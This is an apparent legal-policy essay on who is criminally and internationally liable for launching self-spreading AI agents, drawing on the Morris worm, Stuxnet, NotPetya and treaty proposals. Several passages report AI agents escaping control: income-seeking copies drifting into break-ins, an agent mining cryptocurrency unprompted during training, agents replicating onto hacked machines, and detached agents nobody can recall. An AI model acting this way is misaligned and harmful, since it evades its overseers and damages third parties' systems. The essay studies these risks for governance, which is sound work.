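AI safety laws mostly don't cover the person who launches an agent, but computer crime laws apply to that person directly. Under those laws, permission must come from whoever is entitled to control the target machine, a point the red-line proposals leave open. A criminal cannot give that permission on the owner's behalf, so the break-in launch is plainly a crime. The rented-server launch is much harder to fit into existing law, because the user may have permission to use every machine and doesn't want to harm anyone.

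### Four states of mind

Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act with a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, distinguishes four:

- Someone acts with purpose when the result is their aim, like a criminal who launches an agent in order to wipe a company's files.
- Someone acts with knowledge when they are practically certain of the result, even if they don't want it. A criminal who is only after passwords may know that the agent will crash some machines.
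- Someone acts recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. The user in the rented-server case knows that the copies may do things nobody can stop.
- Someone acts negligently when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, for example by starting a self-copying agent without ever wondering how to stop it.

A launcher can have different states of mind about different parts of a launch. Robert Morris, whose worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, meant to enter other people's computers but did not mean to crash them. Liability can therefore depend on whether a statute's mental requirement applies to the entry, the damage or both.

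### What the computer crime statutes forbid

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030*), contains three offences of damaging a computer. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has two comparable offences and a third that covers hacking tools.

| Offence | What the launcher does | State of mind about the harm | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
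| US, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program or command that damages a computer without authorization | Intention | 10 years; life if the launcher knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
| US, (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and damages it | Recklessness | 5 years |
| US, (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss | None required | 1 year |
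| UK, section 3 | Does something to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness about impairing a computer, program or data | 10 years |
| UK, section 3ZA | Does something to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, that causes or creates a significant risk of serious damage | Intention or recklessness | 14 years; life in the gravest cases |
| UK, section 3A | Makes, supplies or obtains a program or data for use in hacking | Intention that someone will use it for hacking; for a supplier, belief that this is likely is enough | 2 years |

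The American maximums of ten and five years apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The Act protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including one in another country if its use affects American commerce.

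The British Act deals more explicitly with automation. Causing an act counts as doing it, a series of acts counts as one act, and the launcher need not have had any particular computer in mind. An act is unauthorised unless the person behind it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on the act, or has the consent of someone who is. The red-line proposals lack such a definition of approval. Under section 3ZA, creating a significant risk of disaster can be enough for prosecution, even if no disaster occurs.

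Many other countries have similar offences because of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that lists crimes each member must include in its own law, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. The treaty had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Parties must outlaw entering a computer without right, intercepting private data, damaging data, seriously hindering a system, and making or supplying tools for these purposes. They need only punish these acts when they are intentional, so a country can comply fully without making it a crime to damage a computer recklessly.

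The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime contains much the same hacking offences. In October 2025, 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi, and it will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. India and Norway signed in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. A Russian prosecution official counted 95 signatories the following month, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam reported in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

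Ratification is slower. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Azerbaijan's ratification on 15 April 2026, and its Dutch-language edition lists Vietnam's two days later, but the convention does not appear to have reached 40 ratifications. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that in late November the convention was still untested and states had not agreed how far outside groups could take part in its meetings. Governments are already due to discuss an additional protocol in January 2027, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*.

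### The worm that got out of hand

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University when he wrote his worm. He wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was, according to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard his case in *United States v. Morris* (1991). He designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, and to use so little computing time that it would not interfere with anyone's use of the computers. It could get in through a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password, or by guessing passwords.

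Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it. Each arriving copy therefore checked whether the machine already had one, and did not install itself if it did. But he worried that defenders would program their machines to falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. He also expected that shutting down a machine, which typically happened every week or two, would stop any copies running on it.

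Morris had badly underestimated how often the copies would query each machine. A machine that received 70 queries would end up with about ten extra copies, each of which then searched for more machines. He released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. Soon afterwards, machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. The cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

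A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 version of the Act, which applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes at least $1,000 of loss by damaging information or preventing authorised use. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The argument was plausible because a congressional committee had described the offence as "malicious damage".

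The court rejected Morris's argument that the government had to prove he meant to cause harm, mainly because Congress had changed the law's wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Congress had also chosen the stricter word, "intentionally", to protect people who got into someone else's files by accident, and that concern is about access. The government therefore had to prove only that Morris meant to get into the computers.

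Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorised access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could legitimately send mail to other machines on the network. The court replied that he had used the mail program to get into other computers, not to send mail. He had also designed the worm to reach computers where he had "no account and no authority, express or implied". The trial court gave him three years of probation rather than prison, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his own supervision.

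Congress has since split the offence into the three shown in the table. The third, (a)(5)(C), preserves the rule from Morris's case but carries a maximum of one year for a first offence. To seek up to five years under the current law, prosecutors would have to show that Morris was reckless about the damage. They would have a reasonable argument, because he knew that extra copies could crash a machine and allowed some anyway to make the worm harder for defenders to stop. Someone who leaves out a stop command today because the police might find and use it makes a similar choice.

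The Morris case therefore helps prosecutors against someone who uses an AI agent to break into computers and then claims that it spread further than planned. Good intentions, a mistaken estimate of the spread and a late attempt to help are not defences, though they may reduce the sentence. But Morris intended the break-ins, and his conviction depended on that.

### Why the break-in case is clear

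The criminal in the break-in case knowingly sends a program that gets into other people's machines. If the agent crashes them, alters their files or takes up so much processing power that the owners can't use them properly, it causes damage as the statute defines it. The worm built by Guan and colleagues took control of 23 machines in an average week-long run, so a similar launch could easily pass the ten-computer threshold. If the criminal only wants to copy passwords, prosecutors don't have to prove any damage, because obtaining information from a computer without authorization is a separate offence, with up to five years in prison when the motive is financial gain.

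The criminal is responsible for using the agent as a tool, although a defence lawyer might argue that the agent chose the victims and wrote the attacks. Morris's worm also found its own victims, but Morris had written the attacks in advance. In any case, the American statute covers anyone who "causes" the transmission, and another federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it. The British wording on causing an act to be done leads to the same result.

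Losing control of the agent does not end that responsibility. Suppose the criminal tells the agent to leave hospitals alone, but a copy shuts one down and a patient dies. A charge based on intentional access to the hospital's computers might fail because the criminal did not intend to attack it. But if the criminal meant to damage other machines, prosecutors could charge that offence and argue that the launch recklessly caused the death. If they prove this, the maximum sentence rises to life. Ordinary homicide law may also apply.

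The police can also act before the agent reaches its first target. Attempt is an offence under both systems, provided the criminal has gone beyond mere preparation. In Britain, obtaining a program or data in order to use it for hacking is itself a crime. Model weights are data, so downloading an open-weight model to launch a worm probably qualifies. The Budapest Convention's tool offence is narrower. It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, which might include the criminal's harness but not a general-purpose model.

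Victims can sue under the American statute for compensation and a court order, but those with small losses may struggle. Only the government, in a criminal case, can add together the losses on all the computers in a connected outbreak to reach the $5,000 threshold. Damage to ten computers is enough for a serious criminal charge but does not by itself let anyone sue. A household that spent $100 on cleaning its computer probably has no claim under the statute, even if the worm infected a million others.

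### Why the rented-server case is not

The user in the rented-server case has the hosting companies' permission to run software on their machines. The copies pay rent and leave other customers' systems alone. The damage offences in the table all require unauthorised access or an unauthorised act, so none applies here, even if the launch was foolish.

If a hosting company's terms forbid self-copying agents, breaking them is probably not enough for an American hacking charge. The Supreme Court's first case on the federal hacking statute was *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), according to Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he could use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to open that part of the database, even if not for that purpose. It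 did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

British law might treat the same breach differently, since liability depends partly on whether the person in charge of the computer consented to the act itself. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), an English court held that a company's consent to receive email did not cover the millions of messages a former employee had sent to disrupt its server. A host that banned self-copying agents has arguably not consented to one. But the user must also know that the host has not consented, and must intend or recklessly risk impairing a computer, program or data, and copies that behave like any other paying customer's software do not impair any of these.

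Suppose one of the copies starts breaking into other people's computers because it can earn more that way. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent trying to maximise its income could drift into crime like this even if its launcher had a harmless aim. The break-in is unauthorised and may cause damage, but the launcher did not intend the access. American law punishes recklessness about damage only when the access was intentional. British law accepts recklessness about impairment but requires knowledge that the act was unauthorised. Neither law covers a launcher who was merely reckless about whether the agent would break in.

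This is a gap in what the law forbids, so a full confession would not close it. It results from a reasonable choice by Congress to spare people who entered a computer by mistake or through carelessness. In 1986, almost nobody could carelessly launch software that would break into a computer without being instructed to.

Prosecutors could argue that the user was wilfully blind. American courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This argument could reach a user who told the agent to make money by any means and then arranged never to see how. It is weaker against someone who thought a break-in was possible but unlikely. It may also fail because the American offences require intentional access, and wilful blindness usually substitutes for knowledge rather than intent.

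It is now harder for a launcher to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to ignore the rules. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers linked to Alibaba found that an agent called ROME had attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training without explicit instruction. OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face. However, two incidents don't show that such behaviour is likely in any particular launch.

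### Projects that already give agents money

People have already built parts of the rented-server case. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes AgentKit, a set of tools from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents manage their own wallets, and ElizaOS, a framework for creating agents that trade and issue cryptocurrency. Such a wallet suits an agent because whoever has the secret key controls the money, and no bank checks that the account holder is human.

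Qu and colleagues give two examples of partly independent agents. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In Spore.fun, agents reproduce, evolve and compete in a shared environment. Both resemble the rented-server case, but Qu and colleagues regard them as only partial steps, so neither is evidence of a reckless launch in the full sense. Most such projects depend on selling meme coins (novelty cryptocurrencies), and a change in one platform's rules could cut off their income.

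To be fully independent, an agent would need an expected income that at least covers its costs, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. It would also have to start new copies faster than other people shut them down. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach", because the agent no longer needs its launcher.

They offer only modest evidence that agents can earn enough. One person reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, just enough to rent one GPU at the lower end of the prices that Air and colleagues give. In a 2025 test, one of the best agents of the time completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, far too few to support itself. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure probably understates what agents can earn now.

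*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey by researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic group, warns about what it calls unstoppable autonomous agents. It says someone could deploy an agent specifically so that it persists, or an ordinary agent could escape and copy itself. In either case, if the agent ran on decentralised services, there might be nobody with the authority or ability to intervene. The survey says current models can't replicate onto outside machines, but it relies on the older RepliBench tests, and Palisade's agents have since copied themselves onto machines they broke into. Identity checks, the obstacle the survey mentions, are still relevant to an agent that has to open accounts and rent its servers.

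Some supposedly autonomous agents may also be ordinary software, or people, marketed as autonomous. Other IC3 research covered more than 1,900 projects and found that most AI-agent cryptocurrency platforms showed no clear evidence of trading autonomously, although their tokens had a combined valuation of over $3 billion, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. People clearly want agents that run themselves, which makes a reckless launch plausible, but these examples don't establish that one has happened.

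### What other law could do before anyone is hurt

Fraud is the most promising charge if the user lied to get the servers. An agent may need a human's help to pass an identity check, and a user who supplies a false name or invents a business purpose has deceived the hosting company. The charge may apply even if the company was paid, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that tricking someone into a transaction can be federal fraud even if the defendant never meant to cause a financial loss. But the lie must be important to the deal, and a user who gives a real name and answers every question truthfully commits no fraud.

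A charge of attempt is unlikely to succeed. Someone attempts a crime only if they are trying to commit it, and the rented-server user is trying to earn money. The risk that the copies will later commit crimes does not make the launch an attempt to commit them.

Some laws punish dangerous behaviour in general. In England and Wales, section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly create a risk of serious harm to the public, or a section of it, without a reasonable excuse. Serious harm includes injury, property damage and serious inconvenience. The offence does not require unauthorised access to a computer. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

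This modern form of public nuisance describes the rented-server launch more closely than any other existing offence considered here. The prosecution would still have to prove that the copies posed a risk of serious harm and that the user realised it. That may be difficult if the copies have only written blog posts and paid their server rent. The offence is best known for its use against protesters, and a case about software would probably be novel.

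Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, but the Model Penal Code's version requires a danger of death or serious bodily injury. It might cover launching an agent with access to medical equipment, but not launching one whose most likely victims would lose only money or data.

Financial regulation does not fill the gap either. American rules on transmitting money apply mainly to businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency, not to people who merely use it, and an agent that pays for servers from its own wallet looks like a user. The IC3 survey compares this with the prosecutions of Roman Storm and Alexey Pertsev over Tornado Cash, a service that disguised the origin of cryptocurrency. The American case depended on the argument that maintaining the service meant running a regulated business, not on who first wrote the code. If liability depends on continued operation,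 the law gives people who launch self-spreading AI the wrong incentive, because a launcher who walks away has a better defence than one who stays to supervise.

Breach of contract is easier to prove than a crime. If a hosting company's terms prohibit self-copying agents, it can close the account and claim any losses. But it first has to notice the breach, and each company can act only against the copies on its own machines. If the terms don't mention such agents, there may be no breach.

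A negligence claim requires a victim who can show that the user owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and thereby caused them a foreseeable kind of harm. Launching an agent with no way to recall it would be good evidence of carelessness. But American and English courts are usually reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, the kind this agent is most likely to cause. A court might also regard harm from a copy's unexpected decision, several generations later, as too remote from the launch.

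Even when an AI agent acts independently, courts still look for a responsible person or company behind it rather than treating the agent as the defendant. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are not in common use and carry a serious risk however careful people are. An agent that nobody can recall fits that description better than most software, because no care taken after the launch will help. However, the rule normally covers only physical harm to people or property. The equivalent English rule, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), concerns dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land, and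 rented servers are not the defendant's land.

None of these civil claims helps much before harm occurs. A court can sometimes order a person to stop a threatened wrong, but the user in this case cannot stop the copies.

### Why a guilty launcher may escape

The remaining problems are about enforcement. They affect the break-in case as much as the rented-server case, and a new offence would not solve them.

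Investigators first have to identify the launcher. Running an open-weight model requires no account with its developer, and the IC3 survey notes that someone can anonymously operate an agent that has a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour may change so much over time that harm becomes difficult to trace to a particular person. This is a problem of causation as well as evidence, since even a known launcher can deny responsibility for what a distant descendant of the agent did.

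Money is often the best lead, but its usefulness depends on the agent's design. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, all the copies share a wallet with the launcher. In the second, each copy has its own wallet but passes part of its profits to the launcher as a kind of tax. Both leave a trail of payments, and the shared wallet also gives the authorities a single fund to seize. In the third, each copy keeps everything it earns, so investigators have no profits to follow to the launcher. Qu and colleagues expect the designs that profit the launcher to appear first, which would help investigators somewhat.

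Prosecution is also harder when an agent crosses borders. Palisade's agent spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. Canada, the United States and Finland belong to the Budapest Convention, which provides for cooperation on evidence and extradition. India, Russia and China do not, and India has only signed the UN convention. American and British courts can try some launchers who acted abroad, but someone must first bring them to court, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens.

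A launcher may also be unable to pay. If 1,000 infected companies each lose $5,000, the total is $5 million, far more than most individuals own. Funds held by the agent might help cover the losses. A convicted hacker forfeits property used in the crime and any proceeds. The companies behind the dollar-linked cryptocurrencies USDC and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. Other cryptocurrencies have no issuer who can do this, so the authorities would need the wallet's secret key, which perhaps only the agent has.

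Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of liability will deter everyone, because some launchers may act out of ideology or curiosity and deployment is cheap. Their argument is stronger for anonymous launchers than for companies and researchers, who have reputations and assets to lose. Morris, a curious student who did not seek to profit, released his worm despite a federal law against unauthorised access.

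Even a successful prosecution leaves the copies running. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, and hosting companies find and remove 5% of the copies each day. The total then grows by about 5% a day and doubles about every two weeks, whether or not the launcher is in prison. It would shrink only if the companies removed more than 10% of the copies each day.

The authorities can sometimes remove malicious software themselves. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with court approval, had deleted a program called PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers. The FBI could do this because PlugX's developers had built in a self-delete command, which the user in the rented-server case did not do.

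## When the authorizer is a state

According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid hackers to develop the version of PlugX that the FBI later deleted with a court's approval. If the department is right, both the hackers and the FBI acted with the approval of their own authorities.

This makes the state case the hardest for an approval-based ban. A criminal has to argue that their approval counts, while an official can point to a statute, a warrant or a chain of command. That authority is enough even under the reading that only an entitled person's approval counts, unless the entitlement has to come from the owners of the target machines.

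### Why domestic criminal law rarely helps

Hacking statutes usually make exceptions for the state that enacted them. The American one exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American agencies. In Britain, a minister can authorise the intelligence services to act abroad under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, and officers are then not liable under British law for the authorised acts. A unit that exceeded its orders might commit a crime at home, but this section concerns launches that the state validly ordered.

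The victims' country can apply its own criminal law, but it has to identify and arrest the officers. Foreign officials may claim immunity for what they did on their government's behalf, though states disagree about how far that protects them. State immunity will often block victims' claims against the government itself.

### Whose act it is

Under international law, the signed orders that satisfy the ban are also strong evidence that the state is responsible for the launch. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it as a legal duty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their instructions, and it cannot excuse a breach by showing that its domestic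 law allowed the act.

A government can avoid leaving that evidence by using contractors or a criminal gang. Another state then has to show that the group acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard in 1986, when it held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan contra rebels did. The United States had armed and financed the contras, but Nicaragua had not shown that it controlled the particular operations.

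Technical evidence of state involvement is also weak. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) is the best-known attempt to apply existing law to hacking by states. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, so it is not legally binding. They concluded that the fact that an operation came from government computers suggests state involvement but does not prove it. An agent's arrival from a third party's hacked server, three countries away from the first server, is even weaker evidence.

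A state that loses control of its agent remains responsible. International law excuses some breaches that result from irresistible or unforeseen events, but not if the state's own conduct created the situation. The state also has to repair the damage and end any continuing breach, but it can't end the breach without a way to recall the agent.

All this settles who must answer for the launch. Whether the launch was wrongful depends on other rules.

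### Which rules a launch would break

States agree that sovereignty applies online, but they disagree about whether it is a rule that a cyber operation can violate. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law contained no separate ban on violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. France took the opposite view a year later. The African Union went further in 2024, calling any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory unlawful. Under the African Union's position, a state's launch of a self-spreading agent becomes unlawful when the agent first enters a foreign computer without authorisation, while under Britain's it depends on what the agent does there.

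The rule against intervention is less controversial. It forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other may decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. A state would probably break this rule if it launched an agent that shut down another country's vote count, but it would not break it by launching one that quietly copied diplomatic cables, because copying doesn't coerce anyone. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force is also binding, but it would apply only if the agent caused serious harm, such as physical destruction.

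A state's best defence is that it was spying, since international law has no general prohibition on peacetime espionage. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* describes the Pentagon's position that international law would probably treat network intrusions "solely to acquire information" like traditional intelligence work. A self-spreading agent fits that description badly. A government that copied the Toronto worm, for example, would take its victims' computing power as well as their secrets, so it would need a broader defence than espionage.

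The UN's norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace are voluntary, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring one. A group of government experts agreed on eleven norms in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Under one, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their international obligations. Under another, they should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. This second norm fits self-spreading AI well, because the agent leaves a working copy of itself with every victim. WannaCry and NotPetya both used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

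The UN's Global Mechanism, which now discusses these norms, held its first meeting in July 2026. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that China submitted a paper urging states not to damage one another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. China's paper also proposed a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. An agent that spread through office computers without affecting critical infrastructure, such as power stations, would comply with the first request.

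The law of armed conflict comes closest to a rule against uncontrolled spread. It prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual (2015) gives the example of a virus programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems, which it regards as inherently indiscriminate. The destruction matters, because the Tallinn experts thought that malware could spread widely through civilian systems without breaking this rule if it damaged only specific enemy equipment.

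This law applies only during an armed conflict, so it would not cover a peacetime spying operation. But it has the advantage of operating before a launch, because states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review every new weapon, means or method of warfare before they adopt it. Lawyers disagree about whether malware is a weapon or only part of a method, a question NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* discusses. An AI agent poses a more practical problem for reviewers, because it will write many of its attacks after the review is finished.

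| Rules | Binding? | What states dispute | What they forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | Mostly, as customary law | Usually the proof, not the principle | Nothing by themselves; they decide who answers for a breach |
| Sovereignty | Yes, as a principle | Whether it is a separate rule that hacking can break | The first foreign intrusion on the African Union's view; nothing separate on Britain's |
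| Non-intervention | Yes | What counts as coercion | Launches that coerce another state |
| UN norms | No | Whether a treaty should replace or supplement them | Nothing legally; they discourage damage to critical infrastructure and the spread of malicious tools |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, during armed conflict | What counts as an attack or a weapon online | Launches whose damage nobody can aim or limit |

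### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two earlier worms, neither of which used AI, show how these rules work in practice. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

Its designers took care to limit the harm. The worm attacked only industrial controllers with a particular configuration, an infected USB stick could pass it to no more than three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012. It escaped from Natanz anyway. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, about 40% of them outside Iran. The worm did no damage to nearly all of these beyond infecting them, and there is no reliable estimate of what it cost to clean them.

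The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible for Stuxnet, but neither has officially admitted it. Some of the Tallinn experts thought Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence. No court considered the question, and Iran brought no international case.

The attackers behind NotPetya were far less careful. In June 2017, they hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It infected the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies and spread through their internal networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The worm even reached Russia, where the oil company Rosneft reported an attack. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate of more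 than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which Russia denied. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", borrowing a term from the law of armed conflict without claiming that Russia had broken that law. American and European sanctions followed, and in October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. None has stood trial. Russia has paid no compensation, and no state has taken it to an international court over the worm. The clearest legal result came from an insurance dispute, in which a New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that the drug company Merck's insurers could not refuse to pay by calling NotPetya an act of war.

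The two cases suggest that the main obstacle is enforcement, at least when a worm is as destructive as NotPetya. For a worm like Stuxnet, the rules themselves are uncertain, and they cover its spread beyond the target least of all. A government could reasonably conclude that it is allowed to let an agent spread through other countries if the agent does little visible damage there.

### A treaty that trusts each government

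A treaty could close some of these gaps, depending on who may grant exceptions. If states adopted the Global Call's phrase "without explicit human authorization" and let each government decide who could give that authorization, the treaty would restrain criminals and companies but not the governments that signed it.

Such a rule can still be useful if approval makes the state liable, as it does in space law. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, private companies need their government's authorisation and continuing supervision, and the government bears international responsibility for what they do. A second treaty makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

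A duty to pay for damage works for satellites because other countries can see a launch and usually know whose it was. A worm carries no registration number, and if its victims can't prove who launched it, the duty has little effect. The approving government has then gained permission while giving up very little.

### A treaty without an authorized exception

By contrast, members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, so no minister or general can approve one. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites agreements on biological weapons as a precedent. The comparison suits self-spreading AI particularly well because a pathogen also copies itself in places nobody chose.

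The ban lets members keep dangerous microbes if the types and quantities are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but nobody may put it in a bomb. The equivalent rule for AI would allow a self-spreading agent to copy itself inside a sealed test network but forbid releasing it onto other people's machines, regardless of who authorized the release.

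The Biological Weapons Convention is weak because it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to bring it into force and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections and limits each member to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes. Inspectors can check that limit by weighing the chemicals, but this would not work for AI agents, because a stock of them fits on a few disks and a government could copy it in an afternoon.

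Some draft agreements would let an international body decide on exceptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposed agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks artificial superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The agreement's first article, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, prohibits signatory states from developing or deploying superintelligence themselves and from permitting others to do so. In a related draft, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, exceptions to the limits on training need a two-thirds vote of an international agency's executive council. These articles concern superintelligence and the training of large models, not self-replication, but their structure would suit a replication ban because it would prevent a government unit from approving its own launch.

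Enforcement provisions are harder to adapt. *Article XII*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would authorise "Protective Actions", possibly pre-emptive, against dangerous AI development, based on the right of self-defence. Such actions would be dangerous against self-spreading agents because the victims may blame the wrong country. The copies would also survive an attack on the unit that launched them.

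*Treaty-Following AI* proposes state agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse a launch that violated the treaty, even if its own government ordered it. But if the treaty allowed any launch a government approved, the agent would carry out the order. The design also assumes that the government wants to comply with the treaty, because a government unit that did not could use an open-weight model without the restriction.

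### The case for letting states approve

Governments have serious reasons to want an exception. Defenders need to build self-spreading agents to learn how to stop them, as Guan and colleagues did in Toronto. The team built limits on its spread into their worm, restricted access to the code and informed several Canadian government bodies. They also suggest adapting the worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. Banning such work would mostly help criminals, who would ignore the ban.

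States also fear being the only ones to comply. Participants in The Future Society's London discussion thought that military red lines would be hard to enforce because governments expect self-imposed limits to put them at a disadvantage. The Soviet biological programme shows that this fear can be justified. A state might also argue that possessing such an agent deters others from using theirs, or that releasing one is sometimes the least bad option. For example, Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone, whereas an air strike on Natanz might well have.

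The main reply is that a government can authorise a launch only on behalf of its own country, but self-spreading software crosses borders. Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of machines outside Iran despite built-in limits on its spread, and NotPetya spread back into Russia, which most Western governments blame for it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues more generally that a patchwork of national rules is ineffective against AI harms that cross borders. An AI agent may be harder to confine than either worm. Stuxnet used fixed code to check for its target, while an agent that chooses its own attacks might misunderstand its limits or find a way around them.

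This reply has little force against contained research, which is meant never to reach anyone else's machines. It also doesn't rule out a government repairing its own networks, though there is reason for caution even there. In 2003 someone released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, and downloaded Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

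The argument from deterrence is weaker than the one from defence. To threaten retaliation, a state must be able to damage a chosen target, and it can do that with tools that human operators direct. Self-spreading adds reach, but it also adds victims in countries that had no part in the conflict. An exception therefore seems justified for contained research and for a state's own systems, but not for release into foreign networks. The difficult case is a war in which a government believes that only a self-spreading agent could reach an isolated target, as Stuxnet's designers may have.

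### What governments have said so far

Governments have discussed self-replication mainly as something an AI system might do by itself. China has been the most explicit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an official framework from 2024 did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition from China's cybersecurity standards committee, keeps that principle and warns that AI is beginning to improve itself. In May 2026, Chinese regulators also issued guidelines under which users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, a condition that a military unit would arguably meet if it launched a self-spreading agent on purpose.

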